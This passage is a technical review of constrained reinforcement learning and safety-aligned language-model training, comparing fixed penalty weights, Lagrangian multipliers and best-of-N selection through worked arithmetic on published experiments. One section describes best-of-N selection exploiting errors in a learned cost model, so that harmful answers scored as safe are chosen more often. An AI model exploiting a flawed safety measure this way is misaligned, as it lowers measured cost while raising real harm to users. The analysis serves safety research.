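The calibration only reweights 20 stored answers per prompt. Its failure to meet the limit of −5.00 therefore shows only that 20 answers are too few, although Chittepu and colleagues describe the limit as infeasible for the base model. If the costs of the answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is 2.75 below. Ten times the computation would therefore lower the reachable cost by about 0.9 standard deviations. Adding a fixed refusal to each prompt's stored answers takes less computation and guarantees that the lowest cost is no higher than the refusal's.

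### Would retraining reach further?

Training can make safe answers more common, so it may meet limits that selection can't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* tests this on the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B, with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three, and the paper's own method, HC-RLHF, met all five. There was only one run per limit.

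A limit of −12 can't be compared directly with the −4.50 that best-of-20 reached. The two papers use separate cost models trained only on comparisons, so neither scale has a meaningful zero, and a cost of −12 on one scale may be no safer than −4 on the other.

To show that retraining can achieve a lower safety cost than best-of-N selection, a developer would have to score both systems with the same cost model on the same new prompts. The trained model's average cost should be lower than the average you get by taking the lowest-cost response of N for each prompt, with N as large as the developer can run. Since training and selection both exploit errors in the cost model, independent judges should confirm the difference. They should also rate helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request could pass the cost comparison.

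### A grid that is too narrow or too coarse

If the lowest reachable cost is below the limit and the sweep still finds no feasible policy, the largest weight in the grid may be too small. A sweep from 0 to 10 would have missed the weight of 17.4 that LARA chose for the limit of −4.50. The range a developer needs also grows with the scale of the reward. LARA's halving search has a fixed upper end too, and if the search returns that value, the developer should check whether the cost there meets the limit.

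A grid of weights can also miss a good policy. If the limit on safety cost is 20, the delivery robot's best policy is to skirt the hazard zones, and any weight between 0.5 and 2 selects it. A grid of 0.1, 0.3, 3 and 10 has no weight in that range, so the sweep finds only two policies, cutting through the zones at a safety cost of 40 and going the long way round at a safety cost of 5. Only the long way meets the limit, so the developer would choose it and get a reward of 60 instead of 90.

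The two policies themselves show where to look next. The weight at which they score equally is the difference in their returns divided by the difference in their costs:

λ = (100 − 60)/(40 − 5) ≈ 1.14

At this weight both policies score about 54.3, but skirting the zones scores 67.1. In the three-action problem, the same formula gives a weight of 1 for fast and safe, and no action scores higher than they do at that weight. When no policy scores higher than the two at the weight where they tie, they are adjacent on the edge of the attainable set, and a finer grid can't find a policy with a cost between theirs unless it ties with them. The developer then has to mix the two or accept the safer one. The test is conclusive only if the search at that weight finds the true maximum, which a retrained sweep may fail to do.

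### Critics and policies that can't represent the safe option

A frozen control agent may have learned from data that contains no safe behavior. Suppose every robot in the logs entered the yard and went through the hazard zones at a cost of 10, when going around them would have cost only 1. Budget-conditioned reachability, Brahmanage and Kumar's method, learns the lowest attainable cost separately from reward, which makes it useful for checking whether a limit is feasible. But it builds on algorithms that never evaluate actions missing from the data, so on these logs it would estimate a lowest cost of about 10 and wrongly rule out a limit of 5.

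The way these algorithms estimate a best value can also make a limit look slightly harder to meet than it is. They find the value by penalising errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other. To estimate a lowest cost, the penalty must be heavier when the estimate is too high. Suppose the logs contain two equally common actions with costs of 2 and 10, and squared errors count nine times as much when the estimate is too high. The best estimate v minimises:

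0.9(v − 2)² + 0.1(v − 10)²

This gives 2.8, although the lowest cost is 2. A limit of 2.5 would appear infeasible.

A critic that does score unlogged actions can make the opposite mistake by predicting too low a cost for one of them, so that the sweep passes an unsafe policy. A critic trained on a different policy can make either mistake, as in the delivery robot's choice between the road and the yard. In both cases, the developer can run the agent in a simulator and compare its actual cost with the prediction.

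Sometimes the critics are accurate but the policy can't express the behaviour that the limit requires, and raising the weight doesn't fix this. Many control agents draw each action from a single bell curve, so they can't steer sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half. A language model that always picks the most likely token can't randomise at all.

### Three tasks where no tested weight worked

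A failure during training shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) introduces ACPO, which limits the average cost per step, and compares it with two standard algorithms, PPO and ATRPO, trained on a weighted combination of reward and cost. Agnihotri reports that on three tasks the constraints "cannot be satisfied for any value" of the weight. In Ant-Gather, a four-legged robot collects green balls and should avoid red ones. In Bottleneck, the agent controls some of the vehicles in merging traffic, and the others may move slowly for at most 10 seconds. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights at nine junctions, and a light may stay red for at most 5 seconds in a row.

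His weight ℓ runs from 0 to 1, with 1 − ℓ on reward and ℓ on cost, so the exchange rate used elsewhere is λ = ℓ/(1 − ℓ). The results he shows use ℓ between 0.45 and 0.60, or λ between 0.82 and 1.5. He doesn't list the other values he tried. At ℓ = 1, reward disappears from the objective and λ is infinite. If a policy trained at ℓ = 1 still exceeds the cost limit, no other weight is likely to help, and the cause must be something other than the weight.

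The formula also makes ℓ an unusual weight. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, g and a the gradients of reward and cost, c the current excess over the limit, and δ the allowed size of a step. Each update maximises:

(1 − ℓ) g·x − ℓ[c + a·x + ½ x·Hx − δ]

The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

x = H⁻¹[((1 − ℓ)/ℓ) g − a]

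The part that lowers cost, −H⁻¹a, doesn't depend on ℓ, so increasing ℓ only shrinks the part that raises reward. The excess c no longer appears, so the part that lowers cost is the same whether the policy is far over the limit or already within it.

On Ant-Gather, a fixed weight alone probably doesn't explain the failure. ACPO met the limit, so a feasible policy exists. With only one limit, a large enough weight should then produce a feasible policy, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit and training solves the weighted problem. Either Agnihotri didn't try large enough weights, or training failed to solve the weighted problem. BVF-PPO's results give some support to the second explanation. BVF-PPO turns the overall limit into limits on individual states and doesn't rely on a fixed weight, but it also failed on all three tasks.

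The algorithms differ in other ways that could matter. When ACPO can't find an update that meets the limit, it takes a recovery step, which the two weighted baselines lack. In Agnihotri's main setting, this step puts a weight of 0.75 on the direction that lowers cost and 0.25 on the direction that lowers reward. His list of settings also includes a cost critic for ACPO but none for the baselines, which may have made their cost gradients less accurate. PPO used a discount factor of 0.999, although the tests measured averages over 1,000 steps. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because ATRPO optimises averages directly and failed too. For every method, he trained stochastic policies but tested deterministic versions of them, which can have a different cost.

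In Grid and Bottleneck, ACPO itself had more violations, so the results don't establish that training could have found a feasible policy there.

Training at ℓ = 1 to see how low the cost goes would help to separate the causes. So would starting weighted training from ACPO's feasible policy for Ant-Gather. If the cost then rises above the limit, the weight is probably too small. If it stays within the limit, the weight was probably large enough and training from scratch failed to find the policy.

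### How an unsafe policy passes

Cost measurements are noisy, so a policy that exceeds the limit can pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 25, a policy's true cost is 26, and the measured average has a standard error of 1. The policy passes whenever the measurement is at least one standard error too low, which happens 16% of the time. If a developer tests ten such policies independently, at least one passes 82% of the time (1 − 0.84^10). The policies that pass have an average measured cost of about 24.5, half a point below the limit.

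The results for ten weights in an inference-time sweep are rarely independent, because the developer usually tests all the weights on the same prompts. The true risk is therefore between 16% and 82%. But if the prompts happen to be easy, every weight looks safer than it is.

The simplest remedy is to choose a policy on one set of data and test it again on another. In the example, the chosen policy still has a 16% chance of passing the second test, so an unsafe policy gets through both stages about 13% of the time. Requiring an upper confidence bound on the cost to meet the limit is better. A 95% bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured average, so a policy passes only if that average is 23.36 or less. A policy with a true cost of 26 passes about 0.4% of the time.

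This stricter test also rejects some safe policies. A policy with a true cost of 23 now passes only 64% of the time. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and raise its pass rate to 99%. The developer must also avoid testing a new candidate on the same confirmation data after each failure. If ten policies have true costs barely over the limit, each passes a 95% test almost 5% of the time. If their results are independent, at least one passes about 40% of the time. With ten candidates on the same data, each needs a 99.5% bound to keep the total risk of passing an unsafe policy at 5%.

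### The test in HC-RLHF

HC-RLHF applies this idea to language models. It splits the prompts into two sets, trains on the first and keeps the second for one final test. If m test answers have an average cost c̄ and a standard deviation s, the upper bound is:

U = c̄ + t·s/√m

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the acceptable error rate δ. If U is within the limit, the algorithm returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

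The algorithm returns an unsafe model only if U is within the limit and the true cost is above the limit. In that case the true cost is higher than U, which happens with probability at most δ.

A model trained to meet the limit exactly would often fail this test, so HC-RLHF trains against a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The multiple is larger than in the final test because training checks many versions of the model against the same data, and some will look safe by luck.

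In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 clean runs would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is fair evidence for the claim. But every candidate passed the final test, apparently because the stricter training constraint had already made them all safe, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

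### Rare, severe harm

The t-test assumes that the sample average roughly follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few rare costs are enormous. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000 and all the others have a cost of 0. The true average is 1, which exceeds a limit of 0.5. But a test of 400 answers will include no high-cost answers 67% of the time. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so U is zero and the model passes, even though δ is supposed to cap the chance of passing an unsafe model at 10%.

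As an alternative, the HC-RLHF paper offers Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs. But with costs from 0 to 1,000, approving a model against this limit would take at least 4.6 million test answers.

Even a perfectly measured average cost can hide severe harm. Suppose every answer from one model has a cost of 1, while a second model's answers have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 90 in the rest. The second model looks safer under a limit on average cost, because its average is 0.9. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 5% of answers, favors the first model, whose CVaR is 1 compared with 18 for the second.

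Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, work with a family of such measures. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the answers stay at or below. A spectral risk measure is:

ρ = ∫ Q(q) φ(q) dq

with q running from 0 to 1. The weights φ(q) are never negative, never fall as q rises, and average 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and a weight of 20 on the top 5% and 0 elsewhere gives the CVaR in the example. If one model's Q(q) is at or below another's for every q, all of these measures are at least as low for that model. Economists call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance.

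Their training method, RAD, compares the model with a reference model and requires:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

This measure adds up the improvements over the reference model but doesn't subtract the places where the trained model is worse. If the first model in the example is the reference, the second model scores 0.99 and meets a requirement of κ = 0.9, even though its worst answers have a safety cost of 90 instead of 1. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself establish dominance. A developer could add a second constraint that limits how much worse the model gets in total. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD gave less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, and was competitive in helpfulness.

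A tail limit is easy to use with best-of-N. A higher weight never raises the cost of the answer chosen from a stored batch, so it never raises any spectral risk measure of cost across the prompts. The same halving search therefore finds the weight for a CVaR limit. But estimating the tail takes more data than estimating the average, since the worst 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten answers.

### Errors in the cost model and changes in the prompts

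All these tests measure cost with a learned model. If that model rates a harmful answer as safe, a confidence bound on its scores won't reveal the error. Selection makes such errors worse because it favors the answers with the lowest cost scores. Suppose 1% of the answers to a prompt are harmful but get the lowest cost scores of all. With a large weight on cost, best-of-20 returns one of them 18% of the time and best-of-200 does so 87% of the time, so actual harm rises with N even as the measured cost falls.

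*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related result for reward. If the reward model has a typical error of ε under the base model, best-of-N can fall short of the best policy by at least about 0.17ε√N, or 0.75ε for 20 draws and 2.4ε for 200. The proof uses an answer that the reward model misjudges and that has a probability of about 3/N, so N draws almost always include it. These are worst cases, but they show that drawing more answers to reach a lower cost can backfire. This is one reason to have people read some of the answers that the sweep selects at high weights.

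The prompts can also change after release. Suppose 5% of the calibration prompts are attempts to extract harmful answers, with an average cost of 10, and the rest average −5. The overall average is −4.25, which meets a limit of −4. If the share of such attempts doubles to 10%, the average rises to −3.5 and exceeds the limit, even though the model and the weight are the same. The HC-RLHF guarantee explicitly assumes that the prompts don't change in this way, and the HC-RLHF paper mentions users who rephrase requests to avoid detection.

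LARA chooses its weight cautiously, from the upper end of many resampled estimates, but this offers limited protection. Resampling changes the share of each kind of prompt only about as much as chance would, and it can't add a kind that the calibration set lacks. Measuring cost separately for each kind of prompt is more informative, because the developer can then calculate the share of attack prompts above which the average cost would exceed the limit. In the example, that share is 6.7%.

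### In what order should a developer look for the cause?

It saves work to check the reachable cost first, since a finer grid can't help if the limit is out of reach.

1. Ignore reward and select for low cost alone, with the same N and sampling settings as in deployment. If the average cost is above the limit, draw more answers, add a refusal to each batch, or retrain. For a control agent, run the policy that the critics rate as safest and measure its actual cost.
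2. If the limit is within reach, find one weight that breaks it and one that meets it. Try the weight at which the two resulting policies score equally, and repeat with the closest pair on either side of the limit until nothing scores higher.
3. Fix the weight, N, the sampling settings and the cost model, then test the result once on fresh prompts with an upper confidence bound. If it fails, collect new data before testing another candidate.

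## How do fixed weights and Lagrangian training compare in experiments?

Almost every experiment that compares fixed weights with Lagrangian training trains a new policy for each fixed weight. These experiments test whether the weight should stay constant or adapt during training, but they don't compare a frozen system with a retrained one. The LARA experiments made that comparison, though on only one small language model, and Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, achieved a better trade-off than best-of-20, which leaves it frozen.

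### Eight robot tasks and 25 weights

Spoor and colleagues made the most detailed of these comparisons, which they revised in March 2026. They used eight simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium suite. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot moves around a flat arena and should avoid certain areas or objects. In the four running tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a jointed body should move forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

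For each task, their retrained sweep used PPO at 25 weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run. From the sweep, they estimated the weight that would just meet each of two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. For each limit, they then trained ten new policies with the weight fixed at that estimate, ten with the standard gradient update of the multiplier, and ten with a PID update. They report returns and costs averaged over the last 5% of training.

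Their weights are not exchange rates between reward and cost. The policy moves in the direction:

(∇J_R − λβ∇J_C)/(1 + λ), with β = |∇J_R|/|∇J_C|

At λ = 1, reward and cost therefore have equal influence on the policy. If the reward gradient is three times as long as the cost gradient, a weight of 1 counts each unit of cost as much as three units of reward. The ratio β changes during training, so the penalty on cost adapts to some extent even when λ is fixed.

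This rescaling makes weights easier to compare between tasks, but the right weight still varied a lot. At a limit of 25, which all eight tasks share, the chosen weight ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the weight from 0.73 to 2.24 on Push, but only from 0.8 to 1.07 on Circle.

### The shapes of the frontiers

On Circle, the measured frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, so tightening the limit from 150 to 50 loses little return, while tightening it from 20 to 5 loses a lot. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

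The Hopper curve can't be the true trade-off frontier, because mixing policies from both sides of the flat stretch would earn more reward than the policies on it. The dip must come from imperfect training, differences between seeds or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied to their curves.

In an exact sweep, return also never increases as the weight rises. The measured curves follow this rule on six tasks, but on Push and Hopper the return rises slightly over a small range of weights. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing over very different seeds may cause this. In a smaller test on Circle, they replaced PPO with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and got a different and generally worse frontier. The results of a retrained sweep therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the task.

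### Which method kept to the limits?

Spoor and colleagues report average costs and returns for two limits on each of eight tasks, which makes 16 comparisons. The table summarises these results.

| | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the limit | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Range of average cost, relative to the limit | 2% to 127% | 78% to 111% | 41% to 275% |
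| Highest return among methods within the limit | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the remaining comparison, Goal at a limit of 25, all three methods were over the limit on average.

The gradient update kept the average cost closest to the limit, never more than 11% above it or about a fifth below it. The fixed weight often kept the cost far below the limit. On Ant with a limit of 25, its average cost was 0.52 and its average return was −2,602, while the PID update had a return of 3,332 at a cost of 18.6.

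On Button with a cost limit of 10, only the gradient update stayed within the limit, with a cost of 7.78 compared with 11.39 for the fixed weight and 15.56 for the PID update. It also earned slightly more reward than the fixed weight (0.47 against 0.28). The PID update earned 3.83, but only by exceeding the limit by more than 50%. With a limit of 25, the fixed weight earned 3.79 at a cost of 14.11, close to the PID update's results with a limit of 10. On Button, the methods seem to reach much the same frontier between reward and cost, and differ mainly in which point on it they reach for a given limit.

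Some results favour the fixed weight. On Circle with a limit of 10, it had a higher return and a lower cost than both adaptive methods, although the difference in return was small compared with the spread between seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, it had a return of 4,089 and a cost of 284, compared with 2,940 and 315 for the gradient update and 3,366 and 387 for the PID update.

The HalfCheetah result is less safe than its average cost of 284 suggests. The cost had a standard deviation of 428 across ten seeds. With that average, the standard deviation couldn't have exceeded about 190 if every run had stayed within the limit of 400, so some runs must have broken it. The count of violations is also uncertain, because in six of the 18 cases where a method's average cost was over the limit, the excess was smaller than one standard error. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should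 train with a stricter limit than they need.

### Was the comparison fair to each method?

The fixed-weight results understate how well a sweep can perform. Spoor and colleagues read each weight off a smoothed curve and then trained new policies with it. On Button with a limit of 25, the resulting cost was only 14.11, and they attribute this to the smoothing. On Hopper with a limit of 400, the chosen weight was 0.07, below the lowest weight in the sweep. A developer would instead pick the best policy from the sweep that met the limit and confirm its cost on new episodes.

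However, the fixed weight had an advantage because its estimate drew on 250 earlier training runs per task, while the adaptive methods started with only the limit.

Averaging over the last 5% of training may overstate how well the adaptive methods meet the cost limit. If the multiplier still oscillates near the end of a run, the average cost can meet the limit while the final policy exceeds it, as in the three-action problem. Testing the saved final policy of each run would show whether this happens.

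The PID update had only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term, and this was probably too slow for some tasks. On Goal with a limit of 10, its average cost was 27.47, or about 17.5 over the limit. An excess of that size raises the multiplier by only about 0.0017 per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates in training (35 million steps, with an update every 20,000). Starting from 1, the multiplier would reach only about 4, below the weight of 4.67 that Spoor and colleagues estimated for this limit. The proportional term was also tiny, whereas Stooke and colleagues had made K_P 100 times K_I in their button task. Because these results come from a slow controller, they don't show that PID control is less accurate than the gradient update.

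### Ethical agents in a survival game

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares a weight sweep with a Lagrangian method in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. The paper sets three rules. Under No Killing, the agent must not kill harmless animals, which are an easy source of food. Under Sustainability, it may harvest up to eight units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation. Under Proportional Force, it must not kill a hostile creature from more than five tiles away.

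Each violation carries a penalty of 10, which the sweep multiplies by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. A violation therefore counts as much as losing 1 to 100 units of reward, depending on the multiplier. The Lagrangian method instead limits the expected number of violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Each agent trained for a billion steps, with three seeds per setting.

An agent trained without any rule earned a return of 37.1 and killed a harmless animal in 95% of No Killing episodes. With violations pushed close to zero, every method earned about 16% less. The sweep and the Lagrangian method lay on the same frontier of average return against average violations. The theory predicts this, because a multiplier that has settled is a fixed weight.

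Singh and colleagues then looked at single episodes and added an agent whose return counts only while the current episode stays within a budget of one violation. The table shows the No Killing results for three agents with similar returns.

| Method | Return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
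| Lagrangian, limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The Lagrangian agent had far fewer bad episodes than the fixed-weight agent, which also broke the rule much more often overall, about 0.9 times per episode against 0.5. Singh and colleagues regard the fixed-weight agent's higher return as an advantage for the sweep. But on a shared frontier, a higher return goes with more violations, so at least part of the difference comes from choosing a looser setting. Another weight in the sweep had a return of 32.9 and an average of 1.18 violations in its worst episodes, close to the Lagrangian figure. The Lagrangian agent's return was higher than 32.9, but with three seeds its measured loss of return was uncertain by about 1.7 either way.

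The per-episode objective made a clearer difference on Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. One seed collapsed in these runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Proportional Force was uninformative because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance.

If only average violations matter, Singh and colleagues consider the methods interchangeable and call the Lagrangian "the simplest good choice". If each episode must stay within a budget, they recommend putting that budget into the objective. Changing the fixed weight or improving the multiplier update is not enough, because episodes under the budget can still offset those over it.

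### When a tighter limit didn't lower the cost

A Lagrangian method is useful only if changing the cost limit changes the policy's behavior. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a case where it didn't. In the paper's FormulaOne task, a simulated race car drives along a walled track with barriers, and each step in contact with a barrier adds 1 to the safety cost. Tetteh and Fleming trained a version of PPO-Lagrangian at three cost limits.

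| Cost limit | Return | Cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 15.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 | 11.5 |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 widened the violation, mostly because the cost hardly changed as the limit fell. The runs at 15 and 35 each used a single seed and a million steps. The figures at 25 match an average over three seeds reported elsewhere in the paper, where the cost had a standard deviation of 6.1, so the difference of 1.8 in cost between the limits of 15 and 25 means little.

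The multiplier may have had too few updates to grow much. A follow-up paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), reports 20,000 steps per epoch and one multiplier update per epoch, which allows 50 updates in a million steps. The earlier paper reports 2,000 steps per epoch, which would allow 500, so the actual number of updates is unclear. At the learning rate of 0.035 that Spoor and colleagues used in the same software, 50 updates would raise the multiplier by only about 1.75.

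Another possible explanation is the optimiser. The follow-up describes updating the multiplier with Adam, which rescales the updates so that a steady cost excess of 27 above the limit raises the multiplier about as fast as a steady excess of 12. If the cost stays above all three limits throughout training, the three runs get almost the same multiplier and should end with almost the same policy.

The constant return is also misleading because it includes a bonus for images that CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, matches to descriptions of good driving. The bonus is up to 0.1 per step, or 100 over a 1,000-step episode. Without it, ordinary PPO earned only 1.3 on this track. In the follow-up, Tetteh and Fleming found that none of the policies they evaluated completed a stage of the route, and that lower costs largely reflected shorter distances travelled. A car can meet a collision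 limit by barely moving, so experiments with either kind of weight need to measure task progress separately.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the Lagrangian method offers no usable frontier over this range of limits. With so few runs and no sweep of fixed weights, the test can't show whether the task, the short training or the multiplier caused this. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), by contrast, a looser limit made a language model's answers more helpful and less harmless, as expected. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance, so they tuned the limit much as others tune a weight.

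### Fixed and adaptive weights in language models

In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, learned multipliers scored well above two hand-picked sets of fixed weights, though a proper sweep might have found a better set. They did sweep a fixed penalty for stepping on lava in their small grid world, with values from 0 to 1. When they combined reward and penalty before normalising, even a weight of 0.01 brought lava visits close to the minimum, so almost no setting in the sweep gave an intermediate result.

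*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) explains a similar problem algebraically for a model that answers questions about images. Let p be the estimated probability that an answer helps with a harmful request. With reward 1 − p and a penalty λp, the score is 1 − (1 + λ)p. GRPO normalises this score within a group, which cancels the factor 1 + λ, so changing λ has no effect on how the model learns from harmful prompts. This holds whether a developer fixes λ or a rule adapts it. In Han's runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer.

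Han then removed the division by the standard deviation and compared several ways of setting the weights. The limits were harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and refusals of 10% of harmless ones. An independent language model judged the answers to about 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

| Weights | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 13.3% | 2% |
| Adaptive, both limits | 12.7% | 2% |
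| Fixed weight of 2 on harm | 9.7% | 4% |
| Adaptive, harm limit only | 9.0% | 3% |
| Adaptive, both limits, corrected scores | 7.1% | 4% |

The adaptive method with both limits did worse than a fixed weight because the scoring model overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. If the measured rate is too high by b, the multiplier steers the true rate towards the limit minus b. Here that target was 10% − 16% = −6%, which no model can reach, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and pushed the model to answer harmful requests. Without the refusal limit, the adaptive method did about as well as the fixed weight.

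Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled answers helped more than choosing between fixed and adaptive weights. The corrected run ended with a harm multiplier of 2.09, almost the same as the fixed weight, yet produced fewer harmful answers. Each row comes from one seed, so small differences may be chance, but over three seeds the correction lowered the share of harmful answers from 11.9% to 6.1%. A biased measurement can't make a fixed weight grow out of control, but a developer who chooses the weight by sweeping against the same biased scores may still pick the wrong value.

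### Weights that follow learning progress

Weights can also adapt during training without a set limit on any objective. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They reason that some objectives are easier to learn than others, so a constant weight wastes effort on an objective that has stopped improving.

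The experiments compared two methods with three fixed weightings. One method keeps the developer's weights but increases the whole reward when the model reaches a new point on the trade-off frontier. Across three training algorithms, this method improved all three objectives in four of nine comparisons and gave mixed results in the other five.

The other method changes the weights themselves. For each objective i it computes:

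I_i = ∇J_i · Σ_k ∇J_k

It then multiplies the objective's weight by an exponential factor that grows with I_i and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. An objective gains weight if it still has a large gradient and learning it also helps the others. The table compares results for Qwen3-8B under this method and under the fixed weighting that put the most emphasis on accuracy.

| Training algorithm | Correct answers, fixed | Correct answers, adaptive | Length in tokens, fixed | Length in tokens, adaptive |
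|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% | 83.6% | 831 | 650 |
| REINFORCE | 76.4% | 80.2% | 1,375 | 1,202 |
| RLOO | 81.5% | 82.0% | 1,100 | 701 |

Clarity also improved in all three cases. With RLOO, however, another fixed weighting reached 83.0% accuracy, slightly higher than the adaptive method. The adaptive method reached its frontier in about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70. It also had the best overall results on a programming task that required balancing correct database queries against security from attack.

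Three fixed weightings are a much weaker comparison than the 25 that Spoor and colleagues used. The gains also shrank when the objectives conflicted. Lu and colleagues found that their methods helped little on two other models, for which shorter answers were less accurate.

The gradient rule would be risky for a safety cost. Suppose the reward gradient has length 2, the gradient for lowering cost has length 1, and the two point in opposite directions. This gives I = 4 − 2 = 2 for reward and I = 1 − 2 = −1 for safety. The weight on safety then shrinks at every step, even if the policy is far over its cost limit, when a Lagrangian multiplier would rise.

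### What each approach costs

Retraining for every weight in a sweep takes a lot of compute at the start, but the results can serve many limits. Each of the 2,480 runs by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 core-hours, for a total of about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. With one seed per setting, a 25-weight sweep of one task would take 575 core-hours, while a Lagrangian method needs one run of 23 core-hours for each limit. The sweep therefore takes less compute only if the developer needs more than 25 limits. Using ten seeds for both methods doesn't change this threshold, because both totals increase tenfold.

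For a single limit, a developer can search for the weight by repeatedly halving the range on a log scale instead of running the whole sweep. Five runs narrow a range of 0.1 to 10 down to weights that differ by about 15%. This still takes about five times as much compute as one Lagrangian run, and a noisy result can make the search keep the wrong half of the range. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids both the search and the multiplier by using a fixed penalty that applies only while a batch's average safety cost exceeds the limit. If the penalty is large enough, the same weight can work for several limits, but each limit still needs its own training run.

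Training for each additional limit may take less compute than a full run. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, the adaptive stage started from a model already trained at a weight of 2 and needed only 20 steps, which took less than an hour. If each additional limit takes a tenth of the compute of the first run, the 25-weight sweep uses less compute in total only when there are more than 241 limits.

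Inference-time selection needs little preparation but costs more for every answer. Best-of-20 writes 20 answers to each query, while a trained model writes one. Suppose a Lagrangian run on a language model costs as much as writing T answers, and calibration needs C answers, which every limit can share. With L limits, N draws per query and Q queries in total, the two approaches cost the same when:

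Q = (L·T − C)/(N − 1)

LARA's calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each, so C is 40,000. If T is 2 million, a figure invented for illustration, best-of-20 uses less compute than training up to about 103,000 queries for one limit, or about 1.05 million queries across all ten for ten limits. Selection therefore suits a service where many customers each want their own limit but ask few questions, while training suits a service with one limit and heavy traffic.

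With more than 25 limits, the developer could instead retrain at 25 weights, using as much compute as generating 50 million answers, and mix neighbouring policies to meet each limit. Best-of-20 would then use less compute only up to about 2.6 million queries, however many limits there were.

These figures leave out the time to score the answers. If scoring an answer for reward and cost takes half as much computation as writing it, the break-even point for one limit falls from 103,000 queries to about 67,000. Writing the 20 answers in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.
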